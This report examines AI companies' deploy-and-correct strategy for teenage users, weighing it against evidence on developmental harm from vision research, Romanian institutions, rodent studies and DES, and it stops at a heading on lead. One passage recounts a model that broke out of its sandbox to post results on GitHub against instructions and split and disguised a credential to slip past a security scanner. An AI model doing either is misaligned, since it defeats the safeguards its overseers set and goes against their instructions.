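# Deployment decisions when users are still developing and harm may be permanent

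## Deploy-and-correct and the conditions it needs

Technology companies seldom understand a new product fully before they release it, so they watch what happens and fix what goes wrong. This report calls that strategy deploy-and-correct, and AI companies call their version iterative deployment. It suits most software because faults tend to appear early and every user gets the repaired version. It is harder to apply to children and adolescents because they are still developing. Some of that development may happen only once, and a harm from those years could outlast any change to the product.

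Suppose a company offers 13-year-olds a chatbot companion that remembers each conversation and continues the friendship the next evening. Early reports are good. Three years later, researchers establish that heavy use leaves many of these users less able to make and keep friends their own age, and the company removes the feature within a week. That is a fast response, but the first users are now 16 and cannot relive the years from 13 to 15 without the companion.

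Those first users form a cohort, a group of people who reach the same age, and so the same stage of development, at about the same time. Two younger cohorts started using the feature while the evidence was building, and another is just turning 13 when the feature is removed. This last cohort benefits fully from the correction. With an ordinary software fault, the people affected are mostly the ones who receive the fix. Here, the evidence comes from the oldest cohort, but most of the benefit goes to children who never used the feature.

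Something roughly similar has already happened. In October 2025, Character.AI, a company whose users talk with invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). Lawsuits and regulatory pressure preceded that decision, whereas the imagined company has a clear scientific finding.

### Why companies learn by releasing

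The philosopher Ibo van de Poel traces the reasoning behind the strategy to Karl Popper, who wanted social reform to proceed by limited experiments, and to the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought that planners mostly have to muddle through. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), van de Poel presents the strategy as an answer to a dilemma formulated by David Collingridge. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know its effects, and by the time they do, it is too entrenched to change. Gradual introduction, with monitoring at each stage, is an attempt to learn the effects before the technology becomes entrenched.

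OpenAI came to the idea through GPT-2, an early language model that it at first withheld for fear of malicious use. OpenAI explains in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it then expected powerful AI to arrive in one jump, so it thought safety meant treating each system with outsized caution. It now expects a series of steps, in which developers can best prepare for the next system by learning from the current one. On that view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI favors deployment because developers learn about risks and misuse from real use, society gets time to adapt, and people receive the benefits.

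The first and strongest reason is that some knowledge comes only from people using the product (learning by use). OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) argues that time and research without wide use (lab learning) can teach only so much, because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a tool. OpenAI therefore planned to release its systems to a steadily broadening group. The same statement set the minimum age at 18, or 13 with a parent's approval, so the group included adolescents.

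The argument about adaptation is weaker for adolescents. Schools, parents and legislatures may need many years to adjust to a technology, and adolescence is short. Even a successful adjustment can come too late for those who were 13 when the technology was introduced.

Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, restates the strategy in *Our principles* and calls it one of the most important things the company has figured out, though not its only means of safety. He also commits the company to erring on the side of caution under uncertainty and relaxing constraints as evidence comes in. For most products these two commitments are compatible. They conflict when the evidence needed is about children and only children's use can provide it, because keeping the constraint out of caution means the evidence arrives slowly or never.

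Where a model's risks outweigh its benefits, OpenAI expects not to release it widely but to test it in controlled settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release only tools that the model has helped to make. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi supports iterative deployment for now, but thinks it is sound only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but in thezvi's view the point of a staged release was to find that out while OpenAI could still switch the model off. Thezvi also warns that developers who wait for visible effects from a fast-growing technology will respond too late. That warning is about dangerous capabilities, but developers who wait for visible effects would also respond too late to a harm that grows slowly in children.

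### A case in which the strategy worked

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a detailed example. The company had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use inside the company and found behaviour that its existing tests had missed.

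In one run, the model was competing in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public code-hosting site. To do so, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access. In another run, a security scanner stopped it from using an access credential, so it split the credential in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them while the program was running.

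OpenAI paused access. Its staff turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session. When they replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. OpenAI then resumed limited access, and there was no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

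Nearly everything about this case favoured correction. The failures unfolded over hours and left records, and there were few users. The model wrote in its comments and reasoning that it was getting round the scanner, so nobody had to guess at the cause. Even so, OpenAI could not undo every effect. It closed the GitHub submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it, though nobody has reported any damage from this. The larger problem was also unresolved. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Dupré, 2026) reports that a month later the company was slowing the development and release of new models over security and alignment concerns.

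### Five steps and what each one needs

A full round of deploy-and-correct has five steps. Companies talk mostly about the first four, which are releasing the product, observing its use, attributing any harm to a cause, and correcting the product. The fifth is restoring the people the product has harmed to roughly where they would otherwise have been.

Release is safe only if exposure stays small until harm shows. Van de Poel's sixteen conditions for responsible experiments with technology in society include two that limit exposure: experimenters should contain risks as far as they reasonably can and scale up deliberately. Software companies can scale up very fast. In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT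 each week at the time.

Gradual release helps with a slow harm only if each stage lasts longer than the harm takes to appear. If the company in the opening case starts with a thousand 13-year-olds and multiplies the group by ten every six months, it will have ten million users after two years and no sign of harm, because the first sign is still a year away. Keeping the group at a thousand for the full three years would have taught the company much the same thing and exposed far fewer users. The drawback is that everyone else would have had to wait.

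A company can observe a harm only if it appears while the company is still looking. Latency is the time from an exposure until someone can measure the resulting harm and attribute it to that exposure. *Methods to recognize work-related cancer in workplaces* uses a closely related term from occupational medicine, the latent period, for the time from first exposure to the occurrence or diagnosis of the disease. A product's years on the market are therefore weak evidence of safety unless one also knows which harm is in question. Van de Poel points out that nuclear energy has more than fifty years of operating experience, but that this is still very little experience of storing waste for up to 10,000 years. Similarly, a company could learn a great deal about offensive replies from three years of chatbot use, but almost nothing about how its users will get on with other people at 25.

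Some harms are also hard to see while they are happening. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, contrast a dangerous answer, which a reviewer can copy and inspect, with a gradual shift in a user's confidence or reliance on an assistant, which may leave no such trace. Each reply can be acceptable while the whole series does harm. OpenAI had a version of this problem with its long-running model and dealt with it by monitoring entire runs. Those runs take place on the company's computers, but much of what matters about a 14-year-old happens at school and at home, where the company has no log and probably should not have one.

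Attributing harm to an assistant is harder still. If a user becomes more isolated while using one, Li and colleagues note, the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the user may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both. Attribution is especially difficult with adolescents, who change a great deal between 13 and 16 whatever they use. A researcher needs to compare them with similar young people who did not use the product, and few of those remain if a whole cohort adopts it. Averages can also hide serious harm to a small group when most users are fine or better off. Li and colleagues give these difficulties as a reason to study long-term use, and say explicitly that repeated use is not in itself evidence of harm.

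Correction requires that the company can still change or withdraw the product, which is often the easy part when a chatbot runs on the company's own servers. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update on 25 April and began to roll it back on 28 April, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). That episode tells us little about slow harms, mainly because a 13-year-old who used the update was still 13 when it was withdrawn. Safeguards for young people have come more gradually. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) describes a year in which the company strengthened its default protections for teenagers, introduced age prediction and expanded parental controls. Anyone who was 13 under the rules of April 2023 was at least 15 when that year of work began. An ordinary programme of improvement can therefore take up a large part of a user's adolescence,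 although this does not show that the earlier version harmed anyone.

Correction must also leave users no worse off, which is not guaranteed. Before Character.AI's ban took effect, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that some young users might be at risk of self-harm or suicide when they lost their chatbots, as reported in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. The company limited daily chat time ahead of the cut-off and gave users lists of other forums and mental health resources. The warning was a prediction and did not rest on a measured effect. Still, taking a product away from a user who has become attached to it does not put them in the same position as someone who never had it.

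Restoration gets the least attention, probably because in most software it happens by itself. Once the company fixes a map that sent drivers down the wrong road, the drivers are fine. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes other losses, where nothing can bring back the earlier state or where what can be done is not enough. It also mentions in passing that outsiders may never know whether it is enough. This closely fits the 16-year-olds, because nobody can observe what they would have been like without the companion, so nobody can say with confidence when they have recovered.

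### Three things that may be irreversible

"Irreversible" is hard to define. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense because time flows, and that a term covering every loss does not help with decisions. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, takes a more practical approach and defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore the way a system functions. Reversibility comes in degrees and depends on how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke them, and whether anything can substitute for what was lost.

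When children use a product, it helps to consider separately the product's adoption, the injury to the person, and the passing of a developmental period.

Adoption is irreversible, or nearly so, when a product is so embedded in schools, friendships and business that no one can readily remove it. Injury is irreversible when the person stays worse off after the exposure ends. Irreversible injury to a person's development is called developmentally irreversible harm. Either kind of irreversibility can happen without the other. An app that no one can remove might only leave its users tired some mornings, and that would end for anyone who gave it up. The companion in the opening case disappears in a week but may leave a lasting deficit. Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, drew much the same distinction from the history of nuclear power in India,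 France and the United States. Bergen considers a technology reversible only if people can stop its further development and deployment and can also undo its undesirable outcomes. Shutting a country's last reactor meets the first condition but not the second, because the waste remains.

When a company says it can always pull a feature, it is explaining that adoption can be reversed, but parents are more likely to be asking whether an injury to their child can be.

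The passing of a developmental period is different again because no product causes it, but it can take away the means of repair. Verbruggen's question about substitutes becomes whether friendships at 17 can do for someone what friendships at 14 would have done. If the years from 13 to 15 are a critical period for some ability, one in which a certain experience is needed for it to form normally, they may not. If those years are only a sensitive period, in which experience has an unusually strong effect, later friendships may make up for much of what was missed, with more effort. Developmental scientists have to determine which kind of period applies to each ability.

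Children also grow up while a product is withheld from them. OpenAI compares keeping teenagers away from AI until adulthood to asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet until 18, and argues that this would leave teenagers less prepared for a technology that will shape their lives. The company has an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, but that doesn't make the point about time wrong. Van de Poel's conditions would also allow vulnerable people into an experiment if they have additional protection or stand to gain particularly from the technology. If the companion had turned out to help shy 13-year-olds make friends, waiting three years for proof would have meant that those children were 16 before they could use it.

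## How experience during development leaves lasting effects

Whether friendships at 17 can make up for those missed at 14 depends partly on whether the brain can still change in the ways the earlier friendships would have changed it. Nobody knows yet whether it can. For vision, researchers know fairly well when the brain begins to depend on experience, what happens during that period and why it ends.

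### A critical period from beginning to end

Signals from both eyes travel to the visual cortex, where most cells in a normal cat respond to either eye. In the 1960s, the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed shut one eye of newborn kittens, opened it months later and recorded from single cells in the cortex. The eye was healthy, but the cortex hardly responded to it. They reported in 1970 that closing an eye for the first three months of life cut the share of cells that responded to it from 85% to about 7%.

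Closing the eye caused this damage only at certain ages. Kittens became vulnerable quite suddenly near the start of the fourth week, when six days of closure did almost as much damage as three months of closure from birth. The vulnerability began to fade between the sixth and eighth weeks and disappeared by about the end of the third month. In an adult cat, more than a year of closure had no detectable effect. Reopening the eye after the vulnerable period restored little of what the kitten had lost.

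The period opens when inhibition matures. Some neurons in the cortex excite their neighbours, and others, which develop later, inhibit them. *Prefrontal cortex development and its implications in mental illness* (Goodpaster, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence in sensory areas, in which a burst of new synapses (the connections between neurons) is followed by a steep fall in excitation relative to inhibition as the inhibitory cells mature. Takao Hensch and colleagues showed in 1998 that this shift causes the period to open. They used mice that could not release enough GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. Closing an eye did not change the cortex of these mice until the researchers gave them diazepam, a drug that strengthens the effect of GABA.

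Once the period begins, the two eyes compete. An open eye sends strong, coordinated signals that make cortical cells fire, and connections that help a cell fire grow stronger. A closed eye's connections weaken, and its nerve fibres retreat as those of the open eye spread. Hubel and Wiesel found evidence for this competition by closing both eyes. With neither eye at an advantage, many more cells kept responding to each eye than to the closed eye when only one was shut.

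The period closes as inhibition matures further and physical structures form that hold the connections in place. Perineuronal nets, meshes of protein and sugar, form mainly around one type of inhibitory cell. Myelin, the insulation on nerve fibres, carries molecules that stop the fibres from sprouting. Goodpaster and colleagues report that these nets are still becoming denser between adolescence and adulthood in the rodent prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead involved in planning and self-control.

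The lasting damage has two causes. The kitten loses the eye's connections because its cortex is sensitive to experience, and it fails to regain them because the cortex then becomes much less sensitive. If the cortex stayed that sensitive, the kitten would easily recover the sight it had lost.

Sensitive and critical periods differ in the chance of later recovery, as Reisinger and Hannan explain in *Developmental Origins of Mental Health and Disorders* (2025). Both labels depend on what happens afterwards, so a scientist who calls a period critical before anyone has tried to repair the damage is assuming that it is permanent.

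Even in vision, what counts as permanent depends on the methods available. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues used an enzyme to dissolve the perineuronal nets in the visual cortex of adult rats. Closing one eye then shifted the cells' responses towards the other eye, as it does in young animals. José Maya Vetencourt and colleagues later restored sight in a long-closed eye of adult rats with the antidepressant fluoxetine. The adult cortex evidently keeps some capacity to rewire but suppresses it. So far this has not helped patients much. When Huttunen and colleagues tried fluoxetine with visual training in adults with amblyopia (weak sight in an eye that did not send clear signals in childhood), it worked no better than a placebo with the same training.

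### Experience that every child's brain requires

Light matters so much to the visual cortex because nearly every animal with eyes has always had it. Fandakova and Hartley (2020), in *Mechanisms of learning and plasticity in childhood and adolescence*, call this kind of development experience-expectant. The nervous system has evolved to receive a particular input during a particular period, and that input organises the brain in much the same way in everyone. The usual examples are patterned light, speech and a responsive caregiver. Experience-dependent processes are lasting changes caused by experiences that differ between children, such as playing the violin or growing up in a fishing village, and they can happen at many ages.

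Children's brains did not evolve to need chatbots or social networks. A child who never uses one may miss something useful, but is not deprived of a required input as the kitten was. If a product does the kind of damage that eye closure does, it most probably does so by replacing something else, such as conversation with friends. It could also teach habits directly. Habits can last a lifetime, but that doesn't show they are impossible to change, because it may be that nobody has tried.

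Children born with dense cataracts are the closest human counterpart to Hubel and Wiesel's kittens, because a clouded lens lets in light but no patterns. In 2001, Richard Le Grand, Daphne Maurer and colleagues reported on 14 people who had their cataracts removed between two and six months of age. After more than nine years of sight, these patients could tell two faces apart normally when the eyes or mouth differed in shape, but did badly when only the spacing of the features differed. A few months without patterned vision, at an age when babies see poorly anyway, had left a narrow deficit that years of looking at faces did not remove.

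The evidence on whether later surgery gives worse results is mixed. Project Prakash, a programme that the neuroscientist Pawan Sinha founded in India, arranges operations for children and teenagers who have been almost blind since infancy. Richard Held, Sinha and colleagues tested five of them, aged 8 to 17, within two days of surgery. The five could tell objects apart by sight, but after feeling an object they picked it out by sight only slightly more often than chance. Some improved greatly within days. Amy Kalia and colleagues, working with the same programme, followed patients who had gained sight at similar ages. Several became much better at detecting faint contrasts, and how much they improved did not depend on their age at surgery. The patients' sight generally stayed far less sharp than normal.

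Different visual abilities therefore have different deadlines for development. The samples are tiny, and the Indian patients had often missed schooling as well as sight, but these limitations probably don't account for the broad pattern. The limits on recovery may last partly because unused cortex takes on other functions. Fandakova and Hartley describe an experiment by Pant and colleagues in which the visual cortex of blind adults responded to spoken sentences. It responded to grammatical complexity only in people blind from birth, not in those who had lost their sight as adults.

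### Children who left Romanian institutions

The strongest human evidence on abilities that matter more to social life comes from Romania. Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime, which fell in 1989, kept large numbers of infants in institutions with poor food and hygiene, little conversation or play, and no consistent caregiver. Two research groups have studied children who left these institutions, following them into adulthood.

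The Bucharest Early Intervention Project began in 2000 with 136 children from six institutions. Their average age was about 22 months. The investigators drew names from a hat to decide which half would go to foster families that the project recruited and supported. The other half received the usual care. Assigning infants to deprivation would have been unethical, so the project randomised only the move to foster care. This makes it an unusually rigorous test of restoration, the last step of deploy-and-correct, in which the exposure ends early, good conditions replace it, and researchers measure how much the children recover.

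Humphreys, King and colleagues, in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, found that IQ at 18 averaged 73.5 in the foster care group, 64.7 in the usual-care group and 94.8 among Romanians who had never lived in an institution. Foster care had thus closed roughly three-tenths of the gap between the usual-care and never-institutionalised groups. The nine-point benefit is a causal estimate, and perhaps a low one, because the authorities eventually moved most of the usual-care children into families too. It is less certain how much of the remaining gap was caused by institutional care, since the never-institutionalised group may have differed in other ways from before birth.

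Practical skills show a similar pattern. Hedrih (2026), in *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later*, reports that Megan Hare and colleagues analysed how well the participants managed communication, self-care and relationships at nearly 19. On average, the foster care group functioned like people aged 15.2 and the usual-care group like people aged 12.5. Both groups were well behind those who had grown up in families. According to Reisinger and Hannan, foster care also helped with language and most psychiatric diagnoses, but not with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

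Foster care may have increased some health risks. *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* reports that, at about 22, participants whom the project had assigned to foster care had a higher body mass index and larger waists than the usual-care group. Rapid catch-up growth after a deprived infancy may be the reason.

Age at placement mattered less than one might expect. Humphreys and colleagues found that each month's delay was associated with an IQ about 0.8 points lower at 18, but the association was weak and only borderline significant. For several outcomes, the advantage of early placement had faded by adolescence, while staying with the same foster family had come to matter more. Children were not randomly assigned to stay with one family, and those with greater difficulties may have been harder to keep in one home. Still, the results do not suggest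 that children stopped benefiting from placement after some point in the second year. Every child in the foster care group had moved by 33 months, so the trial cannot show what a placement at age six or ten would have achieved.

The second project, the English and Romanian Adoptees study, followed 165 children whom British families adopted after the regime fell, with 52 adoptees from within the UK for comparison. The study was not randomised, but the children had entered the institutions as young infants and, as *Do natural experiments have an important future* stresses, virtually none left before 1989, so a child's health had little influence on when they left. *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) reports how the adoptees were doing at ages 22 to 25.

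Those who had spent less than six months in an institution did about as well as the British adoptees on most measures. Many of those who had stayed longer still had features of autism, trouble with attention, or an indiscriminate friendliness towards strangers, despite some twenty years in stable and mostly well-off homes. Their emotional problems were no more common than other children's at age six but became much more common in early adulthood. *Why does early childhood deprivation increase the risk for depression and anxiety* traces the later emotional problems partly to unemployment and poor friendships, which had followed from the earlier difficulties. Yet 15 of those who had stayed longer, about a fifth, had none of these problems at any assessment.

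Intellectual impairment seemed to recover best. At ages 6 and 11, far more of the longer-deprived children than of the British adoptees had an IQ below 80, but by their early twenties the difference had disappeared. An IQ above that threshold does not mean full recovery, however. For *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure*, Mackes, Golm and colleagues (2020) scanned 67 of the Romanian adoptees and 21 of the British ones as adults. The Romanian group's average IQ was still about 11 points lower. Their brains were 8.6% smaller, and each extra month in an institution was associated with a further 0.27% reduction, which neither birth weight nor the available measures of nutrition and genes explained.

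*Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* describes a step change in outcomes at the six-month line. This could mean that a critical period closes early in life, or that deprivation becomes harmful after half a year at any age. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues say they could not separate the effects of age and duration. Almost all the children entered near birth, so a child who left at 24 months had both suffered longer and been deprived at later ages than one who left at four months. A company deploying a product might only have to limit children's hours if the harm depends on dose, but it would have to keep certain children away entirely if the harm depends on age.

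Some of the lasting problems may be treatable. In *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (2026), Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues compared adoptees who had received psychological therapy or special support at school by age 11 with those who had not. Those who had received help improved more between 11 and their early twenties in autism symptoms, attention, behaviour with strangers and IQ, though their adult mental health was no better. The researchers conclude that the problems are "tractable to a degree". I give this study less weight than the Bucharest trial because help went mostly to the children with the most severe symptoms, who also had the most room to improve.

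### Adolescence

All of this concerns infants and toddlers, but the users are often 13 or 14. The prefrontal cortex develops late enough for experience at that age to matter a good deal. *The connecting brain in context* (Baker, Galván and Fuligni, 2024) reviews brain-imaging work on spontaneous fluctuations in cortical activity, which track plasticity in animals. The fluctuations suggest that plasticity falls from childhood onwards in the sensory and motor areas but keeps rising until mid-adolescence in the prefrontal cortex. This evidence is indirect. These scans can suggest that a region is changeable, but they cannot show which experiences change it or whether the changes last.

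Unlike the Romanian studies, experiments on rodents can keep the treatment the same and change only the age at which it is given. Mice are adolescent from about four weeks of age and adult by about 60 days, so a researcher can alter brain activity for a few weeks, stop, and test the same animal as an adult. *Development of the rodent prefrontal cortex* (Chen, Kim and Kawaguchi, 2025) describes an experiment that silenced the input to the prefrontal cortex from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, between days 20 and 50. As adults, the mice had a less excitable prefrontal cortex and poorer cognition. The same silencing in adult mice had minimal effects.

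Other brain circuits are sensitive to experience at other ages. Goodpaster and colleagues report that a drug acting on the brain's cannabis receptors impaired the later development of prefrontal inhibition when rats received it in early or middle adolescence, but not in late adolescence. *The role of sensory experience in the maturation of prefrontal cortical circuits* (Anqueira-González and Canetta, 2026) reports that trimming the whiskers of mice from birth to day 35 impaired prefrontal myelin, but trimming them from day 35 to day 50 did not.

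The findings on isolation are the most relevant to friendship. Mice that lived alone from day 21 to day 35 behaved abnormally with other mice as adults, and Baker and colleagues note that the effects persisted after the animals returned to company. However, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Maternal Stress Primes Adolescent Stress Susceptibility via Microglial Complement-Dependent Synaptic Phagocytosis*, isolated mice from day 28 to day 49 and found no significant increase in anxious or depressive behaviour from isolation alone. Isolation harmed only males whose mothers had been stressed during pregnancy. Both results can be right, since Wang and colleagues started a week later and did not test sociability, but they make it hard to treat adolescence as a single window in which isolation is harmful.

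Researchers have also reversed several of these effects. Stimulating the thalamus in the adult mice restored their mental flexibility, and stimulating certain prefrontal neurons restored social behaviour in mice that had grown up alone. Wang and colleagues largely relieved the effects in their vulnerable males by blocking an immune receptor or activating neurons in the hippocampus during adolescence. These results show that the damaged circuits could still support normal behaviour. But a mouse that behaves normally while a researcher stimulates its neurons has not necessarily recovered, and doctors cannot offer the same procedure to a lonely 17-year-old. A richer environment is closer to something people could use. Anqueira-González and Canetta describe an experiment in which an enriched cage from day 21 to day 56 prevented the cognitive effects of earlier stress. They note that enrichment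 also alters the prefrontal cortex in adults, but that nobody has clearly defined when it works best.

To establish a sensitive period in human adolescents, researchers would have to compare the same experience at different ages and find a larger lasting effect at one of them. Fandakova and Hartley say that whether adolescents have such a period is still under discussion. They describe an experiment in which Fuhrmann and colleagues briefly excluded girls and women from a social interaction. Exclusion lowered mood in every age group but reduced verbal working memory only in the younger adolescents. That suggests greater sensitivity in early adolescence, though the experiment measured an immediate effect rather than a lasting one. In 2022, Amy Orben and colleagues looked for ages at which social media has a larger effect, but they relied on surveys.

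The evidence suggests that some experiences have stronger effects at 13 than at 30, but it does not show that any social ability has a critical period between 13 and 15.

### From transient to permanent

Most of the outcomes discussed so far fall between full recovery and permanent loss, so a four-grade scale describes them better than a division into reversible and irreversible.

| Grade | What happens after the exposure ends | Example |
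|---|---|---|
| Transient | The function returns by itself within days or weeks | Tiredness from using an app late at night |
| Slow to recover | The function returns over years of good everyday care | An IQ below 80 in Romanian adoptees, no longer more common than in British adoptees by their early twenties |
| Costly to recover | The function improves only with sustained special help, and often only in part | IQ in the Bucharest foster care group, with about 9 of 30 points regained |
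| Permanent with present methods | No available help restores the function | Severe loss of sight in an eye that stayed closed throughout a kitten's critical period |

Developmentally irreversible harm includes the two lower grades. The boundary with slow recovery is blurred because a child keeps growing up while the function returns. Someone whose IQ reaches the normal range only at 23 has already gone through school with a lower one. Among the Romanian adoptees with more than six months of deprivation, 40% had no qualifications beyond those that British pupils take at 16, compared with 19% of the British adoptees.

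A single exposure can also harm the same person to different degrees in different areas. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* concludes that recovery may vary with the brain function, the timing and the kind of help, and that full catch-up in height does not guarantee recovery in other areas. A company can therefore infer little about its former users' friendships from the fact that they are doing well at school.

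The Romanian studies are good evidence that an early experience can leave effects that two decades of better conditions do not remove, so it is wrong to assume that children always recover. It is much harder to draw conclusions from them about a consumer product such as a chatbot. *Do natural experiments have an important future* asks whether the findings apply even to milder and more common forms of deprivation, and using a chatbot at home with family nearby is even less like what the children in those studies experienced.

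The institutions deprived infants of nearly everything, all day, for months or years, which is a far greater exposure than a few hours a day with an app. Children who spent less than six months there were largely unaffected in the long run, which is evidence against the idea that such app use must have lasting effects. That evidence is limited because those children were also the youngest when they left, and leaving at a younger age may have protected them as much as the shorter exposure did.

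The exposures also differ in kind, because an institution deprives children of care, while a product adds something to their lives. How similar they are depends on what the product displaces, and the resemblance would be closest if it displaced close relationships. In the Bucharest project, the quality of early caregiving statistically accounted for about half the effect of foster care on IQ. Using a companion for two hours a day is a different exposure if it replaces time with friends than if it replaces television, even if the conversations are identical.

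Age could make a product either more or less dangerous than the infant studies suggest. Closing one eye did not harm Hubel and Wiesel's adult cat, but a kitten would have lost most of the sight in that eye. A 13-year-old may also be past the age at which some kinds of deprivation do lasting damage. But social abilities that develop later may be vulnerable at a later age. Some users may also be far more vulnerable than others. In Wang and colleagues' mice, isolation caused significant harm on the behaviours tested only in males whose mothers had been stressed, and an average over all the animals would have diluted that effect.

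Even if adolescents are highly sensitive to what a companion displaces, the harm would not necessarily be permanent. The loss in the visual cortex lasted because the period of high plasticity ended. In the human prefrontal cortex, plasticity appears to rise until mid-adolescence, so the 16-year-olds who lost their companion in the opening case might have years of fairly high plasticity ahead, when good experiences would also have more effect. To show that their difficulty with friendships was permanent, researchers would have to follow them after the feature was gone, give them good opportunities and real help to make friends, and find that the difficulty remained.

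## How long developmental harm takes to show

In the opening case, researchers established the harm within three years, which was optimistic. A slow harm has to develop before researchers can measure it. They then have to rule out other causes, publish and usually repeat the work before a company or legislature will act. Meanwhile, more children reach the starting age every year.

Suppose 4 million children enter the age group each year, roughly the size of one year group in the United States. If 60% of them use the product and a usable finding takes seven years, 16.8 million children (4 million × 0.6 × 7) will have started using it before the finding arrives. Each further year adds 2.4 million. These totals count all children exposed to the product, whether or not it harms them, and many may be better off for using it.

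The Conversation's *Why exposing young children to AI content could have irreversible consequences* (2026) warns that a whole generation would have grown up with AI before robust evidence emerged. That is true only if companies release their products to everyone at once, because a study may need just a few thousand users.

### How many children a study needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power and a 5% significance level, which means a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. To compare the averages of two groups of equal size at those levels, they need about 15.7/d² people in each group, where d is the difference between the averages in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and on an IQ test it is 15 points. Because d is squared, detecting an effect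 half as large takes four times as many people.

The table applies this to one year group of 2.4 million users. "Serious difficulty" means scoring more than two standard deviations worse than the average non-user. All the figures are illustrative.

| Assumed effect of the product | People needed in each group | Extra children affected in one year group |
|---|---|---|
| Every user does 0.1 standard deviations worse | 1,570 | 14,000 in serious difficulty |
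| One user in ten does a full standard deviation worse | 1,640 | 33,000 in serious difficulty |
| Every user does 0.05 standard deviations worse | 6,280 | 7,000 in serious difficulty |
| An outcome that strikes 10 in 100,000 becomes twice as common | 235,000 | 240 cases |

No parent or teacher would notice a loss of 0.1 standard deviations, which is 1.5 points on an IQ test, but it raises the share of children in serious difficulty from 2.3% to 2.9%. *Brain Tax* (Holtcamp, 2012) argues that small effects of chemicals on children's brains, which researchers often call clinically insignificant, may be insignificant for one child but not for the population. The first two rows of the table also have the same average effect, so a study that reported only averages would show the same result for both.

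### A rare harm: DES

From 1940 to 1971, American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic form of oestrogen, to prevent miscarriage. Its best-known harm appeared in the daughters of the women who took it. The review *Vaginal Adenocarcinoma* describes seven women aged 15 to 22 whom one Boston hospital treated between 1966 and 1969 for a cancer that doctors rarely saw at that age. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues published a comparison of eight patients with 32 other women. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant, and none of the other women's mothers had. *Prenatal Dexamethasone for Congenital Adrenal Hyperplasia* calls this small study the beginning of the end of DES in pregnancy.

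The cancer usually develops between the ages of 15 and 27, with a median of 19, according to *Very late recurrence of Diethylstilbestrol*. Researchers who had followed the daughters only to the age of ten would have concluded that the drug did not cause it. The cancer is also rare. The National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer* puts the daughters' risk at about 40 times the normal level, which is still only 1 in 1,000. Anyone who had followed a thousand of them from birth could have expected a single case and might well have attributed it to chance. Herbst and colleagues found the link with eight patients because they started from the disease and looked back for a cause, and because a cancer so unusual in young women was bound to attract attention.

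Infertility was a far more common result, affecting 33% of exposed daughters by age 45, compared with 15% of unexposed women. If DES caused the whole difference, it left about 180 daughters infertile for every one who developed the cancer. Doctors found the cancer first, partly because infertility is common anyway and partly because it stays hidden until a woman tries to have children. If a chatbot left its users less able to keep friends, that harm would be much more like the infertility than the cancer. Many people who never used a chatbot also have trouble keeping friends, and no hospital would see a cluster of unusual cases.

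The youngest daughters were born in 1972 and reached 19, the median age for the cancer, two decades after the warning. Their later risk is still unclear. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) used cancer registries covering nearly the whole country to compare women born in the DES years with women born earlier. At ages 45 to 49, women born in the DES years had about 3.2 times the expected number of cases, but the plausible range was 1.1 to 15.8. The registries did not record whose mothers had taken DES, so the researchers had to treat everyone born in those years as possibly exposed. A chatbot company's logs could show who used the product and how much, if the company kept them and gave researchers access, but doing so raises privacy problems.

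Doctors had reason to stop prescribing DES in 1953, when a randomised trial showed that it did not help, but *Like mother, like daughter, like granddaughter…* recounts how the prevailing theory led them to overlook the result. It took 13 years to learn that the drug was useless and 31 to learn that it was dangerous. Researchers can often test a promised benefit long before they can rule out a slow harm, so an early trial of the benefit would at least protect children from products that do not work, though not from a companion that comforts them but also harms them.

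### A widespread harm: lead

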